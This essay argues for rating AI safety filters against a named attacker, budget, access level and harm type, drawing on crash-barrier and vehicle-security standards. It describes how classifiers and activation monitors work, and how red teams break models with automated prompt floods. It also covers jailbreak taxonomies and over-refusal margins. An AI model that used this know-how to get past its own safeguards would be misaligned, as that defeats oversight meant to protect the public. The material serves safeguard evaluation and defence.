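# Rating AI safety filters against stated attackers, on the model of crash barriers

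## What a safety filter does and what a rating would say

An AI safety filter is any technical measure that stops an AI system from giving dangerous help. Large language models need filters because a model that can explain a blood test or repair a program may also be able to help someone grow a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Developers put several filters around a model at once. "Safeguards" usually means the whole set of filters around one deployment, which is one model as made available to one group of users.

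There is no settled way to state how strong a set of safeguards is. Developers have mostly compared each model with their own previous one, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a public comparison of four models. Comparing a model with its predecessor shows progress, but not whether the newer model is secure against anything in particular. Road engineers make a narrower and more useful claim. They rate a crash barrier as having stopped a given vehicle at a given speed and angle, and the rating covers nothing else. A similar rating for an AI system would name an attacker instead of a vehicle.

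### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that someone asks a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers, for laboratory help with a dangerous virus.

The same request may meet a different filter depending on which account sends it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, describes programmes that give vetted biologists and security researchers more latitude. OpenAI can also switch the model to a stricter setting for accounts that look risky.

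An input classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into categories such as harmless and harmful, then examines the prompt. OpenAI uses two tiers, which cover the model's answers as well as the prompts. A fast classifier scans every conversation only to check whether it involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), recommends that such filters also examine the earlier conversation, since a user can spread a harmful purpose over many messages. It advises against relying on them alone, because disguised or indirect wording often gets past filters that process only text.

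If the prompt gets through, it reaches a model that has itself been trained to refuse harmful requests. During that training, human or AI raters score the model's responses, and the scores are used to make refusals of such requests more likely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, says these methods are not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, which is why separate monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models. OpenAI trains refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

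Another kind of monitor can read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, while the model composes its answer. When OpenAI's activation classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check runs. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the answer continues. The Google paper favors activation monitors largely because monitors that process text add delay and computation. FAR.AI argues that activation monitors can be harder to fool because they are tied to what the model is computing, though they need careful calibration. Some developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

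An output classifier checks the model's answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to judge prompts and answers separately, but found that an answer can look harmless when judged without the question. The newer classifier in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* judges the two together. The conversation can continue after a classifier flags something. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions that steer the model's response, and on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a blocked request goes to a less capable model.

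The last layer works after the fact. Accounts that trip the monitors often enough go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and OpenAI may then restrict or ban them. OpenAI hypothesizes that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one answer slipping past one layer. That would make this last layer more important than its position suggests.

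Test results depend heavily on which of these layers are running. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, tested versions of a later OpenAI model before its release. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, while the system with the production safeguards on blocked all of them. Anyone who saw only the first result would have badly misjudged the product, but the second alone doesn't show that a single layer blocked nearly all the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Most current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out, and so leave out access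 controls and monitoring after release.

Filters also block legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal, and developers accept some of it on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to catch many requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update two months later cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A measure of strength that ignored over-refusal would give a high score to a filter that blocked everything. OpenAI cautions that some of the high robustness scores of its small GPT-6 Luna model may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

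### Jailbreaks, red teams and success rates

A jailbreak is an input technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks are narrow. Anthropic sorts them into three kinds. Minor jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious because an attacker who needs help with twenty steps can reuse the same technique for each one. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while OpenAI refers only to "many different prohibited requests", so two testers could examine the same technique and disagree about whether it is universal.

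A red team looks for jailbreaks so they can be fixed, and part of this work is now automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute who, when a model refused a request, sent it thousands of machine-generated prompts until it complied.

The most common summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains real help. This rate depends as much on the attacks as on the model. OpenAI ran one fixed set of adversarial prompts against several of its models. In the high-risk biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%, so the attack success rate fell from about 94% to under 3%. Astra is very probably the more robust model, and half of the prompts came from an attacking program that was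 not used in its training. But the 94% is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved with real users, because OpenAI had instructed the attacking programs to defeat its earlier models and ran the test without the classifiers that protect the product.

### Five hours or ten minutes

*State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a conference talk by Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the AI Security Institute, illustrates the trouble with the word "robust". The team needed about 5 hours to break a model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about 10 minutes to break the same model on other harmful requests.

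That is a thirtyfold difference for the same model and testers. Davies attributed it to developers deliberately hardening their models against a small set of the most dangerous requests and doing much less elsewhere. This also explains a common confusion. A system card can accurately describe a model as well defended even when strangers post its toxic output online within a day, because the card and the posts concern different requests.

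Other conditions also affect the result. Davies's team took 10 minutes to get past the filter on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. This is consistent with the 40-fold difference for certain request categories in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies rightly called time "a pretty rough metric". These times come from a practised team with its own tools, and the 10-minute attack on the older model was already public, so that time reflects what attackers knew that month as well as how good the filter was.

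A dispute in June 2026 showed why the conditions for judging a filter should be fixed beforehand. Days after Fable 5 came out, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what looked like forbidden answers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as defeated, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Separately, Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker, widely available models could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument,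 but it is compatible with Amazon's finding. A prompt had got past the filter, but the help it obtained was probably of little extra use to an attacker, a distinction the word "jailbroken" doesn't make.

### The threat envelope

A claim about a filter becomes checkable once it comes with the conditions under which it holds. Those conditions make up its threat envelope, which has four fields:

- Attacker budget is what the attacker can spend, in money, hours, queries or computation. Small failure rates add up quickly here. If each attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, fifty attempts would give about a 75% chance of at least one. One of OpenAI's tests takes this into account by crediting the model only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of *n* attempts.
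- Access level is what the attacker can touch. At the low end is a chat window, followed by a programming interface and then fine-tuning (further training of the model on the user's own data). At the high end are the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. Davies saw much less progress against attackers who hold the weights, because they can remove the guardrails altogether.
- Attack class is the family of methods. A static attack is fixed in advance, like OpenAI's set of prompts, while an adaptive attack changes repeatedly in response to the target.
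- Type of harm is what the filter guards against, and it is the field that separates Davies's 5 hours from the 10 minutes.

A rating must also identify the deployment it applies to, not just the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a single rating for the model would be wrong about at least one of them.

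An invented rating with the fields filled in might read, "With all production safeguards on, this deployment withstood 40 hours of adaptive attack by a skilled team using the public API to seek help with biological weapons." This rating would not cover requests for help with cyberattacks, attacks that use fine-tuning, or attacks that last longer than 40 hours.

### Ratings, rankings and guarantees

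A rating in this sense is easy to confuse with a ranking or a severity grade. FAR.AI's leaderboard runs the same attacks on four models and ranks them by how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each. These costs differ by more than a hundredfold. The ranking helps a buyer choose, but it doesn't show that even the top model is good enough for a particular purpose, and a model can drop a place because a competitor improved. FAR.AI says that holding out against its attacks is "not a certificate of safety", though it does specify most of what a rating needs, including the attacks, the domains and the threshold for success. Anthropic's draft severity scale grades how dangerous a particular jailbreak is, from 0 to 4, but doesn't grade the filter that the jailbreak got past.

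No developer guarantees that its filter cannot fail. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any system built on deep learning. The evidence so far supports them. By late 2025 Davies's team had broken every model it had tried, and in May 2026 The Star reported that the team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Four private red teams later found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found new ones, which it then worked to block.

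The rating is therefore the strongest claim available, provided that the form used for crash barriers also works for AI filters. It may not, because attackers on AI systems, unlike lorries hitting a barrier, study their target and can pass on what they find. Davies reports that each advance by defenders has brought more sophisticated attacks. Attackers can also go outside the stated conditions, with a bigger budget or a method that the testers never tried. It is unclear whether a result obtained under those conditions still predicts anything useful once attackers have read them.

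## How road barriers are crash-tested and rated

Engineers rate a crash barrier by driving vehicles into it under fixed conditions and recording what happens to the barrier, the vehicle and the people who would have been inside. In the United States, AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, sets those conditions in its *Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware* (MASH, 2016). Roger Bligh's *Revolution Requires Evolution* traces the manual back to a single page of recommendations from 1962. The manual now has 276 pages. Bligh manages the roadside safety programme at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, which designs and crash-tests barriers.

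A test of an ordinary roadside barrier goes roughly like this. The developer chooses a test level, which sets the vehicles, speeds and angles. A laboratory builds a full-size stretch of the barrier, works out where each vehicle is most likely to make it fail, and crashes the vehicle there. Engineers then check the results against a list of criteria, which the barrier must meet with every vehicle in the level.

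### Six test levels and one formula

MASH has six test levels for barriers. The small car in the table weighs 1,100 kg and the pickup 2,270 kg.

| Test level | Vehicles | Speed | Angle | Severity of the hardest impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Small car, pickup | 31 mph | 25° | 39 kJ |
| 2 | Small car, pickup | 44 mph | 25° | 78 kJ |
| 3 | Small car, pickup | 62 mph | 25° | 156 kJ |
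| 4 | As level 3, plus a 10,000 kg truck | 56 mph for the truck | 15° for the truck | 210 kJ |
| 5 | As level 3, plus a 36,000 kg tractor with a van trailer | 50 mph for the tractor-trailer | 15° for the tractor-trailer | 602 kJ |
| 6 | As level 3, plus a 36,000 kg tractor with a tank trailer | 50 mph for the tractor-trailer | 15° for the tractor-trailer | 602 kJ |

The last column is the impact severity, the part of the vehicle's energy of motion that is directed into the barrier:

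impact severity = ½ × m × (v × sin θ)²

Here m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed and θ the angle between its path and the barrier. Multiplying the speed by the sine of the angle gives the speed perpendicular to the barrier. For the pickup at level 3, 62 mph is 27.7 metres per second and the sine of 25 degrees is 0.423, so the perpendicular speed is 11.7 metres per second. Half of 2,270 kg times the square of that speed is about 156 kilojoules. At 44 mph, the truck is 29% slower but has half the energy, about 78 kilojoules.

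The angle of impact also affects severity a lot. The level 4 truck is more than four times as heavy as the pickup, but its impact severity is only about a third higher, mostly because it hits at 15 degrees. Iowa's Department of Transportation explains in its design manual that large trucks cannot corner as sharply and generally travel more slowly.

Real tests vary around these values. *Zone of Intrusion Envelopes Under MASH Impact Conditions for Rigid Barrier Attachments*, a report from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, collects dozens of crash tests. The pickup tests at level 3 ranged from about 139 to 187 kilojoules, partly because MASH allows small deviations in speed and angle. Two barriers with the same rating may therefore have taken hits that differ in severity by about a third. That is tolerable when the next level up uses a different kind of vehicle, but it means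 that each level covers a range of severities.

### Why the worst case is only a practical one

AASHTO's rule is to test barriers under the "worst practical conditions". Only about 2% of passenger vehicles weigh less than the small test car, and about 7% of real crashes have a more severe combination of speed and angle than the test.

Iowa DOT gives somewhat different figures. It puts the speed and the angle each at the 85th percentile, based on investigations of vehicles that ran off high-speed roads, and the small car at the 5th percentile for weight. The speed and angle figures are probably compatible with the earlier ones, since a crash that is both unusually fast and unusually steep is rarer than one that is only fast or only steep. The small-car figures conflict, but not by enough to change the argument.

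"Practical" mostly means affordable, because a barrier that could stop anything would cost too much to put along ordinary roads. AASHTO acknowledges that someone has to decide how much to spend on safety, and it sets stricter limits where safety is cheap. Manufacturers know how to make lamp posts that break away gently, so AASHTO limits the speed at which an occupant would hit the car's interior to 16 feet per second for those posts, compared with about 40 for other hardware. The limit for lamp posts is stricter because manufacturers can meet it, since an impact at a given speed does the same damage in either crash.

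This part of the method would be the hardest to copy for AI filters. Road engineers could choose the 93rd percentile because they had records of real crashes. No comparable record exists of attackers on AI systems, and the attackers who succeed are the least likely to appear in one. Testers could still name the attacker they imitated when they rate a filter, but they couldn't say what share of real attackers is weaker.

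MASH also saves money by testing only near the ends of the range. AASHTO assumes that a barrier that can handle both the small car and the pickup will handle everything in between, and reports that this assumption has been reasonable for most hardware. Cable barriers are one exception. They must also pass a test with a mid-size saloon of about 1,500 kg, because the front of such a car can push between two cables. Ordinary steel guardrail is exempt from this test, and the exemption later turned out to matter.

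Engineers aim the test vehicle at the barrier's critical impact point, which Iowa DOT describes as the location most likely to produce a failure. MASH provides charts and tables for finding this point on common designs. For a new barrier, the National Academies' *Development of a MASH Barrier to Shield Pedestrians, Bicyclists, and Other Vulnerable* (2024) combined MASH's guidance with computer simulations of the crash. Choosing this point is the closest that barrier testing comes to an adversary, though engineers look for it only once, before the crash.

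### Stopping the truck without hurting the people in the car

The pass criteria fall into three groups:

- Structural adequacy: the barrier must redirect the vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop. It may bend, but the vehicle may not go through, under or over it.
- Occupant risk: nothing may break into the passenger compartment, and the vehicle must stay upright, with no more than 75 degrees of roll or pitch. Two further limits apply to the forces on the occupants.
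- Vehicle path: after the impact, the vehicle should not be thrown back into traffic or into another object.

The first force limit applies to the speed at which an unbelted occupant would strike the inside of the vehicle. The National Academies give a preferred value of 30 feet per second and a maximum of 40. The second applies to the occupant's deceleration after that impact, with a preferred value of 15 g and a maximum of 20.49 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

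The vehicle's path matters less than the other two groups of criteria. Iowa DOT writes that a smooth redirection "is preferred", and the National Academies' listed criteria for level 3 barrier tests all belong to those other two groups. A barrier can pass even if the vehicle ends up somewhere undesirable.

Barriers are tested with both a pickup and a small car, and a barrier that stops the pickup but injures the car's occupants fails. Engineers therefore cannot simply make a barrier as rigid as possible. The pickup tests the barrier's maximum strength. The small car delivers only about half as much energy, around 75 kilojoules, but it is lighter, so a rigid barrier changes its speed more abruptly. The car can also slide under the barrier, catch a wheel or roll over.

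For AI filters, the corresponding problem is over-refusal, so a filter's rating likewise needs a test with harmless requests alongside the attacks. Unlike the small car, which the barrier should redirect, a student with a harmless question should get through the filter.

Two barriers that pass at the same level can behave differently. AASHTO compares a rigid barrier, which doesn't move but slows the vehicle violently, with a flexible one, which is gentler but needs a lot of room behind it. The test level doesn't distinguish them, so a highway engineer also has to read the test report. AASHTO lets road agencies decide where to use each level. Texas uses level 2 on roads of 45 mph or less and level 3 on faster ones, according to TxDOT's *Roadside Safety Hardware Crash Criteria*.

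The European standard, EN 1317, includes more of this information in the rating. For permanent barriers, its containment classes run from N1 and N2, which involve only cars, through H1, H2 and H3 to H4, which involve buses and lorries. Class N2 requires tests with a 1,500 kg car at 110 km/h and a 900 kg car at 100 km/h, both at 20 degrees. By the formula above, the heavier car's impact is about 82 kilojoules, close to MASH level 2. The top class, H4b, uses a 38-tonne articulated lorry at 65 km/h and 20 degrees, for an impact of about 725 kilojoules, more than any MASH level. EN 1317 also grades how hard the impact is on occupants and how much space the barrier needs. AASHTO tried to harmonise its conditions with the European ones but expected differences to remain because roads and traffic differ.

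### What a federal letter vouches for

State transport departments decide which barriers to install, and federal money pays part of the cost. To help states choose, the federal government reviews crash tests and writes letters to manufacturers. For example, the Federal Highway Administration wrote to Hill & Smith about Zoneguard, a portable steel barrier (FHWA, 2020).

In the letter, FHWA agrees that Zoneguard met the criteria for MASH level 3. States can claim federal money for it "if installed under the range of tested conditions". For the tests, the laboratory pinned a 250-foot length of the barrier to an asphalt pad, with anchor points about 33 feet apart. The small car hit it at 61.3 mph and the pickup at 64.0 mph, both at 25.2 degrees. A contractor who set the barrier on bare soil or left out the pins would be using an untested installation.

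Zoneguard passed both tests. The pickup pushed the barrier back by about 25 inches, so the barrier could have struck a road worker standing half a metre behind it. The pickup then left the barrier, ran into a ditch and stopped 280 feet from the point of impact. Neither fact counts against the rating, but the barrier's movement would matter a great deal to someone planning roadworks.

Most of the letter consists of disclaimers. FHWA does not approve, certify or endorse the barrier, and it does not predict the outcome of any real crash. It ran no tests of its own and relied "solely" on results and certifications from the manufacturer and the laboratory. The attached form discloses that the manufacturer paid the laboratory for the tests. The letter does not cover modified versions, and FHWA expects Hill & Smith to certify to buyers that the barriers it ships have the same chemistry, mechanical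 properties and geometry as the one tested.

The letter has no expiry date, but FHWA can revoke it if the information was inaccurate, the testing was flawed, the product differs significantly from the tested version, or safety problems appear in use. FHWA also forbids reproducing the letter except in full, "to prevent misunderstanding by others". This is a sensible precaution for any conditional rating, because a seller will want to quote only the favourable sentence.

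FHWA's *Federal-aid Reimbursement Eligibility Process* describes the letters as a service that no state is obliged to use, but in practice people treat them as more than that. When FHWA asked for comments on the process, Louisiana's transport department replied that it lacked the staff and experience to judge crashworthiness itself and relied on the letters instead. Virginia's department thought that no other organisation could take over FHWA's role. Both replies appear in FHWA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), which also gives an estimate of about 50 requests a year.

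FHWA avoids calling its letter a certificate, but at least one state uses it as one. Customers who can't test an AI filter themselves would probably likewise disregard the developer's caveats.

The laboratories' independence is another weak point. *Highway Safety* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that states generally required crash testing but that their practices were inconsistent. According to Boston 25 News, the report also found that six of the nine accredited US laboratories evaluated products developed by employees of their own parent organisation. GAO regarded this as a potential threat to the laboratories' independence, which does not mean that any result was wrong.

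### When the vehicles change

A barrier's rating can become outdated even if the barrier doesn't change. MASH replaced the 1993 criteria in NCHRP Report 350. According to TxDOT, the main difference was a larger and taller test pickup, because vehicles on the road had grown. The small car's weight and impact angle also changed. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *TTI Advances Research on EV Safety and Roadway Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the new criteria led manufacturers to redesign some of their hardware.

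Under the initial plan, when MASH came out in 2009, hardware accepted under Report 350 could stay in place, and manufacturers could keep making and installing it. Only newly developed hardware had to meet the new criteria. Deadlines for new installations came later. In Texas, the deadline for ordinary steel guardrail was the end of 2017. ENR's *GAO Recommends Improvements in FHWA Guardrail-Test Oversight* quotes GAO's 2016 conclusion that states' conversion to the newer standard "has been slow". Some of the delay was reasonable, because replacing every older barrier at once would have been enormously expensive. But it meant that for years a "crash-tested" barrier could have been tested with either the Report 350 truck or the different truck used under MASH.

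Electric vehicles have since raised the same problem. They typically weigh 20% to 50% more than petrol vehicles, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Nebraska experts weigh highway safety and electric vehicles* (2024). In October 2023 the university's crash-test facility drove a Rivian R1T, an electric pickup of more than 7,000 pounds, into the most common type of US guardrail. The Rivian tore through with little loss of speed, although the guardrail had passed MASH with a 5,000-pound pickup.

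This failure is unsurprising because, in the formula, severity rises in proportion to mass. At the same speed and angle, the Rivian delivers at least 40% more energy than the MASH pickup, or about 218 kilojoules. The rating did not cover an impact that severe, and passing at the pickup's 156 kilojoules was no reason to expect a pass at 218. *Designing Roadside Safety Hardware for Emerging Vehicle Types*, from the states' joint Transportation Pooled Fund Program, warns that designers have optimised much roadside hardware for the MASH conditions and that it may have "little or no factor of safety" beyond them.

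The more worrying failures involved a different electric car, the Tesla Model 3, which weighs about 3,900 pounds, more than the MASH small car and less than the MASH pickup. In September 2023 the Nebraska team crashed one into the same kind of guardrail, and the car lifted the rail and passed underneath. In June 2024 the Texas institute tested the Tesla against a thrie-beam guardrail, whose rail is deeper, stronger and closer to the ground. The car wedged under the rail, which ruptured and let it through. Bligh had never seen a rail of that type rupture in nearly forty years of work, although engineers had tested it with a bus and a commercial truck during that time.

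The Tesla hit the rail at 62 mph and 25 degrees, which by the formula is an impact of about 121 kilojoules. The rail had withstood 156 kilojoules from the pickup, so the extra weight of electric vehicles can't explain this failure. Bligh suggests that the causes were the car's low centre of gravity, its sloping front and its lack of an engine, which would normally resist the rail as it pushes into the front of the car.

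The assumption about vehicles between the two extremes failed because those vehicles differed in ways that neither extreme represented. A few crashes of one model are enough to show that mass, speed and angle do not fully describe an impact, but they don't show how widespread the problem is.

This is probably the most useful warning in the barrier literature for anyone rating AI filters. A filter that has withstood a team with a large budget might still fail against a cheaper attack of an unfamiliar kind, so a threat envelope needs a field for the class of attack as well as one for the budget.

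Updating the barriers takes years. In July 2024 the Nebraska team ran a fourth test, crashing a Rivian into portable concrete barriers, and University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Nebraska tests suggest U.S. highways not ready for widespread EV use* (2024) reported that all four tests had raised concerns. Ten states then funded joint research on better designs. Caltrans' *Designing Roadside Safety Hardware for Emerging Vehicle Types* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the researchers had written plans for three projects, including a retrofit of the common guardrail, and were waiting for the states to approve them. California expects its part in the programme to end in May 2028, nearly five years after the first failed test. Road agencies can accept that pace because the mix of vehicles changes slowly, but methods of attacking AI systems change within months.

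### When the product changes: the ET-Plus

A rating is also unreliable if the product installed on the road differs from the one that passed the test. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned the ET-Plus, a guardrail terminal made by Trinity Industries. A terminal is the fitting at the end of a guardrail, designed mainly to keep the rail from piercing a car that hits it end-on.

FHWA accepted the ET-Plus in 2000. In 2005 it accepted a version for taller guardrails, with a centre channel four inches wide instead of five, according to ENR's *Guardrail Maker Scores Win in Court Case*. Joshua Harman, a competitor and former customer of Trinity, sued in 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. He alleged that Trinity had made other fabrication changes besides the narrower channel and had not disclosed them, according to Justia's summary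 of *Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc* (2017).

In October 2014, a Texas jury found that Trinity had changed the design without approval and then misrepresented the altered terminals as the approved version, according to Mintz's *Fifth Circuit Decision in Highway Guardrails Case Provides Important Guidance on Materiality* (2017). The jury set damages at $175 million, which was tripled by law to $525 million. According to Raymond and Hurley (2019), the judge added $8,250 for each of 16,771 alleged false certifications, or $138.4 million, bringing the total to $663.4 million.

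In September 2017 a federal appeals court overturned the judgment against Trinity, and in January 2019 the Supreme Court declined to revive it, as Claims Journal (2019) reported. The appeals court held that Harman had not shown that the alleged misstatements mattered to the government's decision to pay. FHWA had known of his claims and kept reimbursing states for the terminal. According to Bacon (2018), the court gave weight to an FHWA memorandum from June 2014, four months before the verdict, which confirmed that the ET-Plus was still eligible.

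Trinity is not liable for fraud, and the jury's verdict no longer stands. But the court decided a question about payments and did not need to decide whether the altered terminal was as safe as the original. Its safety has to be judged from crash tests and accident records.

The case exposed a weakness in the rating system, whichever side was right about the terminal. FHWA reviewed documents about a design but had no routine way to detect whether the manufacturer later made something different. A competitor raised the complaint seven years after the second approval.

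FHWA tightened its rules soon after the trial. FHWA (2015) announced that from January 2016 any proposed modification would have to meet full-scale crash-test criteria. In its guidance, FHWA did not require manufacturers to report "non-significant" changes made before May 18, 2015. In a later open letter, FHWA stopped issuing eligibility letters for modifications to MASH-tested devices. In the Zoneguard letter, for example, FHWA directs the manufacturer to take any changes to the states instead.

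AI developers change their products much more often than makers of road guardrails do. For example, a rating issued before Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards would have applied to a different filter.

### What happens on real roads

AASHTO calls crash testing "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for good performance on the road. The test vehicles travel straight ahead, for instance, whereas vehicles in real crashes are often sliding sideways or spinning. *Development of Methods to Evaluate Side Impacts*, a Transportation Research Board project description, notes that little is known about how compliant hardware performs when a car hits it side-on. MASH has no tests for motorcycles. Kerbs, slopes, soft soil, variations between batches of steel and small installation mistakes can also affect how a barrier performs.

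AASHTO recommends that once a barrier has passed its crash tests, road agencies study how it performs in use. Evidence from real crashes can override the test result. A state may keep using hardware that fails some of the criteria if it has a good record on the road, and FHWA can withdraw its eligibility letter for a tested product that turns out to be dangerous.

This second stage is much weaker than the first. FHWA recommended in 2005, but did not require, that states monitor their hardware and take account of how crews had installed and maintained it. A manufacturer can get an eligibility letter based on crash tests alone, before any vehicle has hit the product on a real road.

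It is also hard to compare real crashes with test results. When a barrier works well, the driver may drive away, and no one records the collision. Serious injuries do get recorded, so crash records tend to make barriers look worse than they are. The lawsuits over deaths and lost limbs in crashes involving the ET-Plus are a reason to investigate that terminal, but no one can tell from them whether it was more dangerous than its rivals without an estimate of how many people hit each type and were unhurt.

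Records from use have the opposite bias for AI filters. A developer can count the requests that its filter blocks but not the successful attacks that no monitor notices, so the records would tend to make the filter look better than it is. A rating for filters would therefore have to depend even more on testing than a barrier's rating does.

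## Ratings for products that face a deliberate attacker

A driver who skids off the road doesn't choose which stretch of barrier to hit, whereas a burglar can look for the thinnest part of a safe. Buyers have still relied for decades on ratings for safes, anti-ram bollards and smartcards, which all face deliberate attackers. The rating schemes fix part of the attack in advance so that buyers can compare results, and leave the rest to the tester so that the test includes a search for weak spots.

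### A truck, a speed and a distance

Vehicle security barriers keep hostile drivers away from crowds and buildings. In the United States they carry ratings under F2656, ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Crash Testing of Vehicle Security Barriers* (2023). It lists six kinds of vehicle, from an 1,100 kg car to a 29,500 kg dump truck, and nominal speeds from 30 to 60 mph. The laboratory drives the vehicle into the barrier and measures how far the vehicle gets past the barrier's front edge. For trucks, it measures to the front of the cargo bed, because a bomb would probably be in the bed.

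The label M50-P1 means that a 6,800 kg truck travelling at about 50 mph got no more than a metre past the barrier. The truck hits head-on, so all of its energy, about 1,680 kilojoules, goes into the barrier. That is nearly eleven times what the pickup delivers at MASH level 3. Grades P2 and P3 allow up to 7 and 30 metres, and their labels include the distance, as in "P2:6.4 m". The driver's survival doesn't affect the rating, though a supplier can add a second crash with a small car to measure the risk to occupants.

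The supplier chooses the vehicle, the speed and the penetration grade to aim for, in consultation with the laboratory's test director. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Vehicle Crash Testing of Perimeter Barriers* (2007), the first edition of F2656, required the test director to centre the impact on the barrier's "most vulnerable section", to within about 30 cm. The adversarial part of the test is therefore one expert's judgement of where the barrier is weakest, tried once on one specimen. ASTM warns that a barrier may respond differently if a vehicle hits it elsewhere.

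Some of ASTM's rules are stricter than those for road barriers. An accredited laboratory may not have a financial interest in the companies whose barriers it tests, or any other affiliation with them. The 2007 edition also required a retest after any design change, unless the supplier could convince the test director that the change made no difference. Once a supplier had committed a barrier to a rating test, the laboratory had to write a report whatever the outcome. This reporting rule is the most worth copying for AI filters, because a published result means very little if the developer can hire ten red teams and publish only the best result.

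The labels have also had problems. In 2007 ASTM still had a grade, P4, for barriers that let the vehicle travel 30 metres or more past them, so a barrier that barely slowed the truck could get a rating. ASTM later dropped the grade, and Department of Defense (2026) leaves P4 barriers off its list of anti-ram barriers. The meaning of P1 has also changed. Until about 2020, laboratories measured penetration from the back of the barrier, and now they measure it from the front. If a truck gets half a metre past the back of a barrier that is two metres deep, the old method gives P1 and the new one gives P2, so a buyer needs to know the edition of the standard as well as the label.

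The international method, IWA 14-1, puts more of the test conditions on the label. BNP Media's training course *Designed to Protect* gives "V/7200[N2G]/80/90:1.0" as the counterpart of M50-P1. This means a vehicle test with a 7,200 kg truck of the European class N2G, at 80 km/h and 90 degrees, with one metre of penetration. The label is ugly, but it specifies nearly all of the tested threat in one line. ISO 22343-1, a full standard, replaced IWA 14-1 in 2023, according to ISO (2023).

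The new ISO standard covers a single impact. It excludes slow encroachment, nudging and ramming, so the rating doesn't apply to an attacker who patiently pushes at a bollard with a lorry. Similarly, a rating for an AI filter tested only with single prompts wouldn't cover attacks made over a long conversation.

### Ten-mile-an-hour bollards on Bourbon Street

An accurately rated product can still be too weak for the attack it faces. In April 2024 the engineering firm Mott MacDonald reported to New Orleans on how fast an attacker in a Ford F-150 pickup could enter Bourbon Street, a crowded nightlife strip. The modelled speeds ranged from 12 mph for a tight turn to 70 mph for a straight run, according to Reuters' *New Orleans’ planned new Bourbon Street barriers only crash-rated to 10 mph* (2025). The city chose bollards rated for 10 mph, below even the slowest modelled speed.

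Energy rises with the square of speed, so the 12 mph impact carries 44% more energy than the same truck at 10 mph, and the 70 mph impact carries 49 times as much. The product's name included its rating. The Center Square's *New Orleans City Council launches investigation into Bourbon Street safety barriers* (2025) gives the name as "RCS8040 S10", in which S10 stands for an impact at 10 mph. Ratings of this kind come from ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Surrogate Testing of Vehicle Impact Protective Devices*, a separate low-speed test with a 5,000-pound vehicle.

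The city had practical reasons for its choice. Its previous bollards slid along tracks in the street, which jammed with litter, including Mardi Gras beads. Workers had to reach into filthy water to unlock the bollards. ASIS International's *Bourbon Street Reopens* reports that local business owners also said the bollards disrupted deliveries and so were often left down. The new posts weighed 44 pounds each, so one worker could put them out every evening. Similar posts rated for 20 mph weighed 86 pounds. Mott MacDonald judged the strongest class, which can stop 15,000-pound vehicles at 30 to 50 mph, "not compatible" with daily removal, because crews would need a crane or other heavy machinery.

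A weak bollard that is in place every night may protect people better than a strong one that is left lowered. A crash rating can't show which is better, and ASTM says its ratings do not address "operational suitability". AI developers face a similar trade-off when a strict filter annoys legitimate users so much that someone loosens it or turns it off.

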